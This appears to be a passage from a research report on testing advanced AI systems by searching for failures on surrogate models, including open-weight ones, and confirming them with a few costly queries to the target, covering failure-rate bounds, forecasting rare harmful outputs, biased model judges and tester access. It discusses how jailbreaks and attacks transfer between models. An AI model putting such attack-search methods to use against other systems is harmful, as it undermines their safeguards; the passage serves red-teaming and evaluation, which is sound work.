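With f at 10% and no failures in 50 trials, q is at most 5.8%, so p is at most 0.58%/r. That limit is about 0.7% if r is 80%, 5.8% if r is 10%, and 29% if r is 2%. Testing 50 random inputs without a failure would give a limit of 5.8%. Measuring r requires a sample of the target's failures found without the surrogate, which a tester who has seen no failures doesn't have. The weighting that Uesato and colleagues used doesn't require r, but it requires some queries on inputs that the surrogate predicts are safe.

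Another approach is to learn more from each query to the target. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful response, even when it has not yet produced one. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to predict the highest such probability in a much larger set. They assume that the negative logarithm of this highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

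For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful response, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have about a 0.2% chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

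Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as those the model will later receive, so they don't cover an attacker who invents a new method. They also need either the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs or many runs of each prompt, and repeated runs would be unaffordable at $300 each.

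### Recognising a transferred failure

A failure on the target is easy to confirm when it can be checked automatically, as when KataGo loses a game or Leela gives two evaluations that can't both be right. Many tasks at which a system might outperform people have no such check, and a tester might use another language model as a judge instead.

A model that shares errors with the target is better at finding the target's failures as a surrogate, but less likely to detect them as a judge. Kim and colleagues found that a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it shares. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own are wrong. A superhuman target would often be more accurate than any available judge.

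Suppose the target is wrong on 5% of questions and the judge on 15%, and the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the target misses. If the target and judge give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared errors, as on Helm, the judge overlooks 30% of the target's errors. It flags the rest, 3.5% of all questions, along with correct answers to another 12.5%. So only about a fifth of the flagged answers are wrong, and someone still has to identify them.

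A judge from another developer may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade answers by 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

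A tester can avoid judges by limiting the search to tasks whose answers can be checked independently, such as proofs in Lean or forecasts that can be compared with later events. The results then provide little evidence about the target's other work.

### What outside testers can use

Outside testers often can't access a developer's smaller or earlier models, so their surrogates are mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these had lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

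The lag may be longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It describes its data as imperfect and notes that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

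A surrogate that is four months behind may still be accurate enough to share many of the target's errors, but it tends to share fewer if it comes from a different company or has a different architecture. In the Hugging Face data, two models agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors if they came from the same company, and on another 7.6 points if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, where the regression did not include architecture, a shared company added only 2.2 points. These figures come from exam questions. The disadvantage of using an unrelated surrogate may be much larger for attacks, since jailbreak images transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other.

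### Surrogates to propose, target queries to confirm

As a compromise, testers can search for failures on surrogates and use a few target queries to check the results. If 10% of candidates transfer, roughly the rate for R1 after the check by hand, a tester needs 29 independent candidates for a 95% chance of at least one failure, which costs $8,700 at $300 a run. At the humanoid predictor's rate of 3%, the tester needs 99 candidates, which cost $29,700. This works well for showing that a failure exists, provided someone can recognise it.

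Using every query on the surrogate's best candidates would be a mistake. With 100 queries, a tester might use 50 on those candidates, 30 on randomly chosen ordinary inputs and 20 on repeating any failures to see whether they recur. If none of the 30 ordinary inputs caused a failure, the failure rate on ordinary inputs could still be as high as 9.5%. But the surrogate would have had no part in choosing these inputs, so if one did cause a failure, the tester could run it on the surrogate to see whether the surrogate would have caught it.

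Testers need only black-box access to confirm candidates. But the developer needs to give them a fixed version of the target, with the same reasoning or search settings that users will get, and let them submit the same input more than once. If filters block harmful requests before they reach the model, testers also need to know which candidates were blocked, because those candidates didn't test the model.

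A developer could let testers search for attacks by querying a smaller model from the same family, or an earlier version of the target, hosted on the developer's machines. The Go adversaries trained with this kind of gray-box access. The model that testers query should have had the same defensive training as the target, as with hardened image classifiers. It would also help testers to know which published attacks that training included, so that they don't take the failure of a familiar attack as evidence that new ones will fail too.

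A developer unwilling to give even this much access could run the candidates itself and report the results. The tester would have to trust the report, and the developer could train the target against the candidates before running them. Testers could reduce that risk by asking the developer to commit to one version of the target in advance and holding some candidates back for a later check.
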